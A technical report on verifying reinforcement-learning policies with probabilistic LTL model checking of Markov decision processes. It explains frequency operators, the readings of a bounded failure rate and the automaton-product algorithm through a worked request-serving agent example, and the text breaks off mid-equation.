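# Verifying reinforcement-learning policies that may fail at a bounded rate: what LTL model checking of Markov decision processes can do

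## Policies, Markov chains, decision processes and temporal logic

Probabilistic model checking verifies systems that behave partly at random. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model and writes the requirement as a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events follow one another in time. An algorithm then computes the probability that the model satisfies the formula. Unlike a batch of simulations, this computation covers every behaviour the model allows, including very unlikely ones. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to the 1980s, when researchers devised algorithms to compute the probability that a randomised program satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL). General-purpose checkers such as PRISM and Storm are now mature, and researchers have applied the technique to systems such as the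 Bluetooth protocol and pacemaker designs.

Reinforcement learning produces a newer kind of system to check. An agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the result is a policy, a rule for picking actions, now usually a neural network. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such policies can fail under rare conditions and that testing alone cannot rule this out. They also separate checking whether the network picks a bad action for a given input from checking behaviour over time, because a policy that is sound at every step may still fail as errors build up. In a random environment even a good policy sometimes fails, so a realistic requirement limits how often it does. Such a limit concerns behaviour over time, so checking it requires a model of the environment as well as the network.

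### Decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Bellman and Howard first studied in the 1950s. An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a transition function Δ. For each state s and each action a available there, Δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states. At each discrete step, the agent picks an available action a in the current state s, and the next state is s′ with probability Δ(s, a)(s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property.

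A labelling function assigns to each state the basic facts that hold there, such as "request" or "dropped", and formulas refer to states only through these labels. In reinforcement learning, an MDP also has a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. Training requires both, but checking whether the finished policy drops requests requires the labels instead.

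An example small enough to compute by hand shows the parts. An agent has to dock before it serves requests. The left dock leads to a quiet zone with probability 0.7 and the right dock with probability 0.4; otherwise the agent ends up in a busy zone. No requests arrive in the quiet zone. In the busy zone, an idle agent receives a request with probability 0.1 per step. It can handle the request with a quick action, which drops it with probability 0.2, or a careful one, which drops it with probability 0.05. The agent serves any request it does not drop, and it is idle again after either outcome.

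| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | left | quiet 0.7, idle 0.3 |
| start | right | quiet 0.4, idle 0.6 |
| quiet | wait | quiet 1 |
| idle | wait | request 0.1, idle 0.9 |
| request | quick | dropped 0.2, served 0.8 |
| request | careful | dropped 0.05, served 0.95 |
| dropped | wait | idle 1 |
| served | wait | idle 1 |

Each state's label is its own name. A run is an infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… of states and actions in which every transition has positive probability. One run of the example begins start, left, idle, wait, request, quick, dropped, wait, idle. Infinite runs are an idealisation, since real agents are eventually switched off, but they give "in the long run" a mathematical meaning.

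### Strategies and policies

The probability of a run in an MDP depends on how the agent chooses its actions, which the MDP leaves open. A strategy specifies this choice. It is a function that assigns to every finite history s₀a₀…sₙ a probability distribution over the actions available in sₙ. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this function an adversary in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, and list "strategies", "schedulers" and "policies" as alternative names. In this report, "policy" means the trained rule by which an actual agent acts, while "strategy" means any rule for picking actions in the model.

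The difference is partly one of memory. A strategy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and the example has four memoryless strategies that do not randomise (two docks times two ways of handling a request). "Careful, except with every tenth request" needs finite memory, since it has to count up to ten. "Careful, except with requests number 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on" is a valid strategy in theory, but no network of fixed size could carry it out because its counter would have to grow forever.

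The best strategy in an MDP may depend on information that a real player would not have. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009), in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, illustrate this with the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with a goat behind it, and the contestant may then switch. Always switching wins the car with probability 2/3, and never switching wins it with probability 1/3. But the MDP's state records where the car is, so a strategy that switches exactly when the first choice was wrong wins with probability 1. A real contestant cannot see that state and so cannot follow this strategy.

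### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one available action in every state, so that the actions can be left out and a single table of probabilities P(s, s′) describes the whole system. Suppose a memoryless policy π picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The chain then has the same states as the MDP, and

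P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Δ(s, a)(s′).

The trained policy in the example docks left and, when a request arrives, is careful 60% of the time and quick otherwise. A request therefore leads to "dropped" with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.11 and to "served" with probability 0.89. From the start, the agent reaches the quiet zone with probability 0.7 and the busy zone with probability 0.3.

Strategies with memory also produce Markov chains, but larger ones. In general, each state of the chain is a whole history, so the chain has infinitely many states. For strategies with finite memory, Forejt and colleagues show how to merge histories so that each state records little more than the MDP state and the memory state, which makes the chain finite.

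In a Markov chain, the probability of a finite sequence of steps is the product of the steps' probabilities. For example, the probability that the agent goes from start to idle, receives a request at once and drops it is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.0033. Measure theory extends these products to sets of infinite runs, including every set that an LTL formula can describe. In probabilistic verification, "certain" ordinarily means probability 1, which is slightly weaker than "on every run", because the model can contain runs that have probability 0. In one such run, the agent stays in the busy zone and no request ever comes. The chance of n steps without a request is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the run has probability 0. Baier and colleagues give the example of a sender that repeats a message until it gets through, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The message is delivered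 within three attempts with probability 0.999 and eventually with probability 1, although the model still includes the run in which every attempt fails.

### Closed components and long-run frequencies

A closed component, or bottom strongly connected component, of a finite Markov chain is a set of states from each of which the chain can reach every state in the set and no others. With probability 1, a run enters one of these components and then visits all of its states infinitely often (Parker 2011, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). The example has two closed components, one consisting of the quiet zone and the other of the busy zone's four states (idle, request, dropped and served). The start state belongs to neither, and the agent never returns to it. The counterpart of a closed component in an MDP with choices still open is the end component.

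Within a closed component each state takes up a definite share of the time. To find the shares one solves the balance equations, by which the share of a state equals the total flowing into it:

x(s′) = Σₛ x(s) · P(s, s′), with all shares adding up to 1.

In the busy zone, we can treat "dropped" and "served" as a single state, "outcome". A request comes only from the idle state, so x(request) = 0.1 · x(idle). Every request leads to an outcome one step later, so x(outcome) = x(request). The three values sum to 1, so 1.2 · x(idle) = 1, which gives 5/6 for idle, 1/12 for request and 1/12 for outcome. These values are the same for every policy, because how the agent handles a request affects neither how long the handling takes nor when the next request comes. The policy determines only how the 1/12 for outcome is split between "dropped" and "served". The trained policy spends 0.11/12, or about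 0.92%, of its steps in "dropped" and about 7.42% in "served".

In a single run, the proportion of the first n steps that a chain spends in a state converges to the share computed from the balance equations. *Markov chains in the long run* sets out this result, the ergodic theorem. The proportion is a better guide than the probability of being in a state at one late step. In a chain of two states that alternate, the probability of being in the first state at step k flips between 0 and 1, while the proportion of time spent there tends to one half. Parker notes that the same equations give the right answer in both cases.

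When a chain has several closed components, one solves the equations for each and weights each result by the probability of ending up in that component. For the trained policy, this gives 0.7 for the quiet zone, 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25 for idle, and 0.025 each for request and outcome. These figures are averages over runs, and no single run matches them. An agent that docks well spends 0% of its time idle in the busy zone, and one that docks badly spends 83%.

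### Linear temporal logic

LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, describes single runs. Its formulas combine labels with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→), and with operators that move along the run. The positions of a run are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a formula holds at a position if the run from that position onward satisfies it. The four most common operators, each read from position 0, are:

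- X φ, "next", holds if φ holds at position 1. X quiet: the agent's first step takes it into the quiet zone.
- F φ, "eventually", holds if φ holds at some position. F dropped: the agent drops a request sooner or later.
- G φ, "always", holds if φ holds at every position. G ¬dropped: the agent never drops a request.
- φ U ψ, "until", holds if ψ holds at some position and φ holds at every position before it. ¬dropped U served: the agent serves a request before it has dropped any.

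"Next" and "until" are the only temporal operators needed, since F φ abbreviates true U φ and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. Under the trained policy, the four examples have probabilities 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.267. The second is 0.3 because an agent in the busy zone eventually drops a request with probability 1. The last is 0.3 × 0.89, the probability of landing in the busy zone and serving the first request. Runs in the quiet zone don't satisfy the formula, because "until" requires that a request is eventually served.

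LTL gets most of its expressive power from nesting its operators. G(request → X served) holds if the agent serves every request in the next step. G F dropped holds if another drop always lies ahead, so that there are infinitely many drops. F G ¬dropped holds if drops eventually stop for good. Parker gives rules for checking the last two patterns using closed components: a chain visits a set B infinitely often with probability 1 exactly when every closed component it can reach contains a state of B, and it eventually stays in B forever with probability 1 exactly when every such component lies wholly inside B. The example chain reaches a component with drops with probability 0.3 and one without drops with probability 0.7, so G F dropped has probability 0.3 and F G ¬dropped has probability 0.7.

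Both rules depend only on which transitions are possible. If better training cut the drop probability from 0.11 to one in a million, with the same docking, G F dropped would still have probability 0.3 and F G ¬dropped 0.7. Counting drops does not help much either. LTL can express "at least two drops" as F(dropped ∧ X F dropped), and a longer formula can forbid a thousandth drop, but in the busy zone the agent exceeds any fixed limit with probability 1. Some LTL probabilities do reflect the drop rate, as the 0.267 above does, but that formula concerns only the first request, which is representative only because the agent handles all requests in the busy zone alike. If an agent handled early requests well and later ones badly, the formula's probability would not reflect its overall drop rate.

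Forejt and Krčál (2015) meet the same obstacle in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, with the example of a network service that answers queries and sometimes shuts down for maintenance. LTL can require that maintenance keep happening and that the service keep answering, but it cannot limit how often maintenance takes place, so they add a frequency operator. According to *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011), PCTL and CSL, two standard logics that put bounds on the probability of temporal formulas, also cannot express that a property holds at more than 80% of the time points on a run.

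An operator of the request-serving agent might accept a policy that drops at most 15% of requests in the long run. The trained policy drops 11% and should pass, while a policy that always takes the quick action drops 20% and should fail. An LTL formula can express the requirement that no request is ever dropped, or that drops eventually stop, but in the busy zone both policies violate both requirements with probability 1. Can a model checker instead verify that the long-run drop rate is at most 15%?

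## What a tolerated failure rate can mean

The requirement that an agent fail "at most 1% of the time" is too ambiguous to check, because it has at least five readings. They differ in whether failures are counted per time step or per request, and in whether the limit applies to each run separately or to an average over runs. One reading concerns short stretches instead of the long run. To write them as formulas, let Dₙ be the number of drops and Rₙ the number of requests among the first n positions of a run. P and E are the probability and expected value over the runs that a fixed policy produces, and limits are taken as n → ∞.

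| Reading | Formula for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| Probability of ever failing | P(F dropped) ≤ 0.01 |
| Frequency within a run | P(lim Dₙ/n ≤ 0.01) ≥ x, for a chosen x |
| Expected frequency | E(lim Dₙ/n) ≤ 0.01 |
| Window limit | Dᵢ₊₁₀₀ − Dᵢ ≤ 1 for every position i |
| Failures per request | P(lim Dₙ/Rₙ ≤ 0.01) ≥ x, for a chosen x |

The next table shows how much these differ for the request-serving agent. It compares the trained policy, which docks left and is careful with 60% of requests, with three simpler ones.

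| Policy | Ever drops | Drops per step, busy zone | Expected drops per step | Probability that a run stays within 1% of steps | Drops per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained | 30% | 0.92% | 0.275% | 1 | 11% |
| left, always quick | 30% | 1.67% | 0.5% | 0.7 | 20% |
| right, always careful | 60% | 0.42% | 0.25% | 1 | 5% |
| right, always quick | 60% | 1.67% | 1% | 0.4 | 20% |

The trained policy meets a 1% limit on drops per step but exceeds a 1% limit on drops per request by a factor of eleven. The ranking of policies also depends on the reading. A policy that docks right and always acts carefully has less than half the trained policy's drops per request, but twice its probability of ever dropping one. That probability depends only on the docking here, because every agent in the busy zone eventually drops a request.

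### One run or the average over runs

The policy that docks left and always acts quickly has an expected drop frequency of 0.3 × 1.67% = 0.5%, half the limit. This figure averages two kinds of run. In 70% of runs the agent reaches the quiet zone and drops nothing, and in the other 30% it drops something in 1.67% of steps. The requirement "at most 1% of steps" therefore holds with probability only 0.7.

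A bound on the expected frequency does limit the share of bad runs. By Markov's inequality, the share of runs with a frequency of at least c is at most the expected frequency divided by c. For c = 1.67% this gives 0.5/1.67 = 0.3, exactly the share in the example. So someone who knows only that the expected frequency is 0.5% cannot rule out that three runs in ten exceed the limit.

Older logics bound the average frequency over runs. CSL, one of the two standard logics with probability bounds, has a steady-state operator S for long-run behaviour. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki point out in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* that S bounds the expected frequency. This is equivalent to bounding the frequency on almost every run if the chain can get from any state to any other, but not in general.

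This agreement arises because nearly all runs of such a chain have the same frequencies. In a finite chain of this kind, a frequency bound holds with probability 0 or 1, as Baier, Bertrand and colleagues (2019) note in *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties*. A probability in between, such as 0.7, arises when chance decides which closed component the run ends up in. The same paper extends the average over runs to properties of the future, such as "until" formulas. It defines the long-run probability as the limit-average probability that the property holds on the rest of a run after many steps.

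### The frequency operator

Forejt and Krčál build the frequency within a run into LTL by relaxing "always". Their frequency operator, written G^p φ, requires φ to hold at a fraction of at least p of the positions, in the long run. For a run w, let

frₙ(φ) = (1/n) · (number of positions i < n such that w from position i onward satisfies φ).

This fraction need not converge, so there are two versions of the operator. Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, define both:

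- G_inf^p φ holds if lim inf frₙ(φ) ≥ p.
- G_sup^p φ holds if lim sup frₙ(φ) ≥ p.

The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the fraction keeps returning, and the limit superior is the highest. Suppose an agent in the busy zone handles one request carefully, the next two quickly, the next four carefully, the next eight quickly, and so on. About two thirds of all requests so far have been handled carefully at the end of a long careful block, and about one third at the end of a long quick block. The agent's drops per request then swing between 10% and 15% forever, and its drops per step between 0.83% and 1.25%. The fraction of steps without a drop therefore has a limit inferior of 98.75% and a limit superior of 99.17%, so G_sup^0.99 ¬dropped holds with probability 1 and G_inf^0.99 ¬dropped with probability 0.

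Behaviour like this needs unlimited memory, so no trained network produces it. With finite memory, the fraction converges with probability 1 and the two versions agree. The difference matters when computing the best or worst value over all strategies. For a tolerated failure rate, the limit inferior is the cautious choice because it requires even the lowest recurring fraction of failure-free steps to be at least p. From here on, G^p without a subscript means G_inf^p.

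Both versions are needed to express the negations of the logic's own requirements, because negating one version gives the other. If G_inf^0.99 ¬dropped fails, the fraction of steps without a drop is below some level under 99% infinitely often. The fraction of steps with a drop is then above some level over 1% infinitely often, so its limit superior exceeds 1%.

The choice of definition also matters when a policy's long-run failure rate exactly equals the bound. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki use limits of the running fraction of failures, but they also describe a "stable" alternative, in which that fraction must stay within the bound from some point on. For example, an agent that is careful with one request in three, chosen at random, drops 15% of requests in the long run. With probability 1, it satisfies "at most 15%" under the limit definition but violates it under the stable one, because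 the running fraction keeps rising above 15%. The two definitions agree for any policy whose long-run rate is strictly below the bound.

A complete specification contains two numbers, and they are easy to confuse. The formula P(G^0.99 ¬dropped) ≥ 0.95 asks that at least 95% of runs have at least 99% of their steps free of drops. The example in Forejt and colleagues' paper has this form. Each server in a cluster waits for a message that makes it either a load-balancer or a worker. With probability at least 0.95, a load-balancer must satisfy

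G^0.99 (r → X(f ∧ F c)),

where r stands for a request, f for forwarding it and c for a confirmation. A worker must satisfy a similar formula with a frequency bound of 0.85: after a request, it processes the request within two steps.

### Steps or requests

The 99% in the server formula is a share of all positions, not of requests, because "if there is a request, then the server forwards it" is true at every position where there is no request. If requests arrived at only 1% of positions, a load-balancer that ignored them all would pass.

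The same happens in the busy zone, where requests occur at one step in twelve. An agent that dropped every request would still satisfy G^0.91 (request → X served), since the implication fails at only 8.3% of positions. Rarer requests make this worse. If a request arrived with probability 0.01 per idle step instead of 0.1, an agent could drop every request and still fail at under 1% of steps.

Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki avoid the problem with a conditional frequency operator, Q⟨ψ₁ | ψ₂⟩, which divides the number of positions where both formulas hold by the number where ψ₂ holds. For example, Q≥0.85⟨X served | request⟩ means that the agent serves at least 85% of requests. If ψ₂ never holds, the Q formula counts as true, so an agent in the quiet zone passes.

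Even a rate per request is an average over requests of different kinds. Suppose that nine requests in ten are easy and an agent serves them with probability 0.99, while it serves the hard ones with probability 0.6. It serves 95% of all requests, but a user who sends only hard ones sees 40% of them fail. A stronger requirement is that every request has at least a 90% chance of success, whatever state it arrives in. This bounds a probability at each state, and the agent violates it. The two requirements coincide only if all requests are alike, although Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki call them similar.

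The frequency operator G^p has no such condition, so a per-request rate needs either conversion to a per-step rate or an added component such as a monitor. In the busy zone the conversion is simple because requests take up 1/12 of steps under every policy. A limit of 15% of requests becomes 0.15/12 = 1.25% of steps, and the formula is G^0.9875 ¬dropped. The conversion fails if the policy influences how often requests come. An agent that could postpone new requests by working slowly would lower its drops per step without serving anyone better.

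### What a long-run limit leaves open

The long-run failure rate is a limit, so changing any finite part of a run does not affect it. An agent that drops its first million requests and then settles at 11% has the same long-run rate as one that drops 11% from the start. G^0.9875 ¬dropped holds for both, but the first agent's operator may have closed the service long before the average recovers.

An agent can also fail infinitely often with a long-run frequency of zero. If drops occur at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the first n positions contain about √n drops, and √n/n tends to zero. Such a run satisfies G^1 ¬dropped but neither G ¬dropped nor F G ¬dropped. A frequency bound of 100% is therefore weaker than "always". Runs of this kind have probability 0 in a finite chain, so only a strategy with unlimited memory can produce them reliably.

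Random variation matters more in practice. The trained policy's long-run drop rate is 0.92%, within the 1% limit, with probability 1. But over the first 1,000 steps in the busy zone, the agent makes about nine drops on average, and in roughly three runs out of ten it makes more than ten, which exceeds 1%. Over 100,000 steps, about 0.2% of runs exceed the limit. If the length of a deployment is known, an operator can check the failure rate over that interval directly. The logic of Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki allows a time bound on the frequency operator, so a formula can express that a property holds at "more than 80% of the first 20 time points".

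### Limits on every window

A limit of "at most one drop in any 100 consecutive steps" is stricter than an average drop rate of 1%. The trained policy averages 0.92 drops per 100 steps in the busy zone, yet it violates this limit with probability 1. After a drop, the agent can be idle for one step, receive a request and drop it, which takes three steps and has probability 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011. Since drops never stop, two of them will eventually come this close together. After any given drop, the next one follows within the same 100 steps with probability about 0.6, so the chance that the first ten drops are all at least 100 steps apart is about 0.03%.

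The limit "at most one drop in any 100 steps" is the LTL formula G(dropped → (X ¬dropped ∧ X X ¬dropped ∧ …)), with 99 terms in the bracket. Like F G ¬dropped, this formula has probability 0.7 under every policy that docks left. Better training does not change that as long as some drops remain. In the busy zone, a window limit holds only if no sequence of transitions can break it, as with "at most one drop in any three steps".

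Real-time engineers call limits of this type weakly hard, or (m,k), constraints. Such a constraint requires a task to meet its deadline in at least m of any k consecutive jobs. These constraints suit systems that choose when to fail, such as a scheduler that can space out the jobs it skips under overload. An agent whose failures come from a random environment cannot control their spacing in this way.

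The fraction of bad windows is a more informative measure for such an agent. Under the trained policy, about 23% of all 100-step windows in the busy zone contain two or more drops. Always acting quickly raises this to about 50%, and always acting carefully lowers it to about 6%. The fraction varies with the quality of the policy, and an operator can set a limit on it.

In *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2024) start from a randomly chosen position in a long run, take the frequencies over the next n steps and measure their average distance from the target. One of their examples is a device that should fail at most once a month. It can meet that limit on average and still fail twice within two weeks with probability 0.2, and its owner will probably consider it unreliable.

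Memory can make a large difference to this measure. In another of their examples, a system should spend 90% of its time running and 10% in maintenance, ideally with one maintenance step in every ten. A memoryless strategy has to decide at random when to start maintenance. It can reach the right long-run shares, but at most 43% of ten-step windows contain exactly one maintenance step. A strategy that counts nine running steps before each maintenance step achieves 100%.

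Klaška and colleagues compute the expected deviation for a strategy with finite memory. From each starting state, their algorithm tracks the probability of every combination of current state and counts so far, and updates these probabilities as the window grows. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when the environment has no randomness, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected, so they use gradient descent to search for good strategies.

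They also compare their problem with the "window mean payoff" that Bordais, Guha and Raskin studied in 2019, which requires the average reward from a given position to reach a threshold at some point within the next ℓ steps. This is more lenient than a limit on the full window, since a good average early in the window is enough. Algorithms can optimise the expected value of the window mean payoff in time polynomial in ℓ and the size of the model.

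### Logics that count, and why most are undecidable

Long-run rates entered formal verification through performance analysis. De Alfaro (1998), in *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems*, argued that the specification methods of the time could not express throughput, average response time or mean time between failures. He introduced "experiments", small labelled graphs that each describe a pattern of behaviour, such as a request followed by a grant or a rejection. The system performs an experiment infinitely often, and the specification bounds its average outcome or duration. For the request-serving agent, an experiment would begin with a request and end with "served" or "dropped". If a drop counts as 1 and a success as 0, the long-run average is the 11% per request. Experiments therefore provide the per-request denominator that G^p lacks. De Alfaro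 also gave model-checking algorithms for systems with both random and nondeterministic choices.

Later work put the counting into the temporal operators themselves. In *Temporal logic for properties with relative frequency*, Decker (2011) wanted to express that a system meets its deadlines in at least 80% of cases. The result was a "frequency until", which Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012) present in full in *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic*. The formula φ U^r ψ holds if ψ holds at some position j and φ holds at no less than a fraction r of the positions before j. With r = 1 it is the ordinary "until".

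"Frequency until" can express that two counts are equal. If at least half of the letters before some marker are a's and at least half are b's, there are exactly as many a's as b's. This lets a formula describe the computation of a two-counter machine, a simple program that can increase two counters, decrease them and test whether they are zero. The run lists the counter values as blocks of letters, and "at least half" conditions ensure that each block has the right length given the one before. The formula then has a satisfying run exactly when the program reaches its final instruction. Since no algorithm can decide that for every such program, none can decide whether an arbitrary formula with "frequency until" is satisfiable.

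Paul Gastin noticed a flaw in the 2012 proof. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2020) repairs it by tying the comparisons to the last separators in the run and checking the computation backwards from there, so the theorem still holds.

Model checking has the same problem, because when a model allows every sequence of letters, checking whether some run satisfies the formula amounts to checking whether the formula is satisfiable. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl et al., 2017) gives an algorithm for flat models, in which each state lies on at most one simple loop. The busy zone is not flat, because its idle state lies on three: a self-loop, a loop through "served" and a loop through "dropped".

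*"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) shows that a logic with weaker operators is also undecidable. Its only temporal operators are "eventually" and one that is true when φ held at half or more of all past positions, and its runs are finite. Applying the second operator to both φ and ¬φ forces φ to have held at exactly half of those positions, which again makes it possible to simulate two-counter machines. Satisfiability and model checking are therefore both undecidable, although restricting negation restores decidability. In *Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014), formulas have average values instead of being true or false, and even approximating such a value is undecidable.

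*Temporal specifications with accumulative values* (2014) adds assertions about sums and averages to temporal logics. Model checking LTL becomes undecidable if formulas can refer to the average over the run up to the current position, but remains decidable if they can refer only to the limit of the average along the whole run. The average up to a position can be used to test whether two counts are equal there, while the limit is the same whether the counts are equal or differ by a constant or by √n after n steps.

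This explains the appeal of G^p, which measures frequency only in the limit. Tomita, Hiura and colleagues (2012) had added mean-payoff constraints, which are bounds on long-run averages, to a temporal logic. Forejt and Krčál then extended LTL with a "frequency globally" operator but no "frequency until". Leaving out "frequency until" makes algorithms possible for a large part of the logic, though not for every formula. It also means that the logic cannot directly express how often failures may occur before some event, as in "at most 5% failures until the first maintenance".

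### Choosing a reading

If a single failure is unacceptable, as with a collision, the probability of failing at least once is the right quantity to bound. It should normally be measured over a finite time horizon, because a failure with a fixed positive chance of occurring at each step will occur with probability 1 over an infinite run.

An expected frequency suits someone who cares about the average failure rate across many independent agents. A company with ten thousand request-serving agents that dock left and act quickly will see a drop rate of about 0.5% per step across the fleet. The customer of one agent needs the frequency within a run, along with a probability bound that limits how many customers may be unlucky.

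Measuring failures per time step is sensible for conditions that last, such as downtime or overheating. For tasks that succeed or fail one at a time, the rate should be measured per task, because a per-step limit is easiest to meet when there are few tasks. Some failures, such as missed control signals, do damage when they come close together. If these failures are random, an operator should limit the share of time windows that contain too many of them, and should set a strict limit on every window only if the agent can control when it fails.

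The operator who accepts 15% dropped requests wants this per-request limit to hold in the long run for each agent, not merely on average. The conversion for the busy zone turns this requirement into P(G^0.9875 ¬dropped) = 1. The trained policy satisfies it. The policy that docks left and always acts quickly reaches a probability of only 0.7, all of it from runs in which no request ever arrives.

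## How maximum and minimum probabilities of an LTL formula are computed

The requirement P(G^0.9875 ¬dropped) = 1 combines a frequency within each run with a probability over runs. Plain LTL covers only the probability, and model checkers have a standard procedure for computing it. The procedure works even while the agent's choices are still open, in which case a formula φ has two probabilities of interest:

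- Pmax(φ), the highest probability of φ over all strategies;
- Pmin(φ), the lowest probability of φ over all strategies.

To compute the maximum probability, the model checker translates the formula into an automaton and combines the automaton with the MDP. It then finds the parts of the combined model in which a run can stay forever and satisfy the formula, and computes the highest probability of reaching one of those parts. The minimum probability is one minus the maximum probability of the negated formula.

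### From the formula to an automaton

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite run, whereas an MDP moves one step at a time. A finite-state automaton connects the two by reading the run's labels in order and updating its state after each one. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the label determine the next state.

A run is infinite, so acceptance depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (H₁, K₁), …, (Hₙ, Kₙ) of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair (Hᵢ, Kᵢ), it visits Hᵢ only finitely often and Kᵢ infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton.

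A two-state automaton is enough for F G ¬dropped ("eventually no more drops"). It is in state "bad" whenever the latest label was "dropped" and in state "good" after any other label. Its only pair is H = {bad}, K = {good}, so it accepts exactly the runs with finitely many drops.

The automaton for ¬dropped U served has three states. It begins in "waiting", moves to "won" if it reads "served" and to "lost" if it reads "dropped", and never leaves either of those states. Its acceptance pair is H = ∅, K = {won}.

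### Why a nondeterministic automaton fails

A nondeterministic automaton can have several next states for the same label, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Such automata are often much smaller than deterministic ones, and they are sufficient for checking systems without probabilities, because the checker searches for a single bad run and can make the automaton's choices knowing the whole run.

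Baier and colleagues point out that with probabilities, there is no straightforward way to define the transition probabilities of the combined model. Letting the strategy make the automaton's choices along with the agent's can give a wrong answer. For example, the formula X quiet ∨ X idle holds on every run of the request-serving agent, because docking always leads to one of these two states. After reading "start", a nondeterministic automaton for this formula might choose between a state that accepts only if "quiet" comes next and a state that accepts only if "idle" does. On every run, one of the two choices is right, but the strategy has to choose before the agent has docked. Its best option is to dock left and choose the state that accepts "quiet", which succeeds with probability 0.7, so the computed maximum would be 0.7 instead of the correct value, 1.

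Kini and Viswanathan (2017), in *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*, define limit-deterministic automata as automata that allow choices only in states that cannot be reached from an accepting state. The automaton that guesses "quiet" or "idle" meets this definition, so the definition alone does not ensure correct probabilities. Kini and Viswanathan use these automata for a coarser question, whether some strategy satisfies the formula with probability above 0, and the answer is the same for a probability of 0.7 as for 1.

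Computing exact probabilities requires an automaton whose choices can be delayed until the random outcomes they depend on are known. A nondeterministic automaton for F G ¬dropped can have this property. The strategy chooses when the automaton moves from its first state to a second state, in which any further drop leads to rejection. The strategy can delay this move until the agent has reached the quiet zone, so the computed maximum is the correct 0.7. Some translations produce suitable limit-deterministic automata for every LTL formula, so a model checker can use these instead of Rabin automata.

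### The product

The combined model is called the product. Its states are pairs ⟨s, q⟩ of an MDP state and an automaton state, its actions are those of the MDP, and its transition probabilities are

Δ′(⟨s, q⟩, a)(⟨s′, q′⟩) = Δ(s, a)(s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s′, and 0 otherwise.

The automaton adds no randomness because the MDP's run determines its moves. Each run of the MDP therefore corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability.

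For F G ¬dropped, the product is no larger than the MDP. Only six pairs are reachable, because the automaton is in "bad" exactly when the agent is in "dropped". For ¬dropped U served, twelve pairs are reachable. The busy zone's states are paired with "waiting", "won" and "lost", because the agent continues to receive requests after the first one has decided the formula.

The automaton state also provides the memory a strategy may need. Suppose a tester wants to see the agent serve its first request and drop its second. The best strategy docks right, handles the first request carefully and the second quickly, and succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.114. The best memoryless strategy in the original MDP always acts quickly and succeeds with probability 0.096. The product has separate "request" states for before and after the first success, so a memoryless strategy can treat them differently.

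### End components that satisfy the formula

In an MDP, unlike in a Markov chain, the strategy affects where a run can stay. An end component consists of a non-empty set T of states and, for each state in T, a non-empty set of permitted actions. No permitted action can lead out of T, and every state in T can reach every other through permitted actions. De Alfaro showed that under any strategy, with probability 1, the states a run visits infinitely often and the actions it takes infinitely often in them form an end component.

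An end component of the product is accepting if its automaton states satisfy the acceptance condition. In the product for F G ¬dropped, the quiet zone is an end component that contains only the automaton state "good", so it is accepting. The busy zone forms three end components, one with only the quick action, one with only the careful action and one with both. All three contain the automaton state "dropped", because either action sometimes fails, so none is accepting.

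The result would change if the agent could also ignore a request and return to idle. The states "idle" and "request", with ignoring as the only action allowed at a request, would then form an end component without drops. The maximum probability of "eventually no more drops" would be 1, which an agent could achieve by ignoring every request.

This accepting component lies inside a larger one that is not accepting, so checking only the largest components would miss it. Listing every component is impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Baier and colleagues describe a method that avoids both problems. For each Rabin pair (Hᵢ, Kᵢ), the algorithm deletes all product states whose automaton state is in Hᵢ, finds the maximal end components of what remains, and keeps those that contain a state from Kᵢ. Maximal end components never overlap, so their number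 cannot exceed the number of states.

To find end components, the algorithm splits the graph into strongly connected parts, deletes every action that might leave its part, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the example, once "dropped" is deleted, the quick and careful actions can both leave the remaining states, so the algorithm deletes them. This leaves "request" with no actions, so it is deleted too. Waiting in "idle" could then lead to a deleted state, so no end component remains in the busy zone. If ignoring is allowed, "request" keeps one action, and the component of "idle" and "request" remains.

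All of this depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. It takes time polynomial in the size of the product.

### The probability of reaching them

An agent that reaches an accepting end component can stay there and satisfy the formula with probability 1. Pmax(φ) is therefore the highest probability of reaching any accepting end component in the product. Let x(s) be this probability from product state s. Then x(s) = 1 if s belongs to an accepting end component, x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to one, and otherwise

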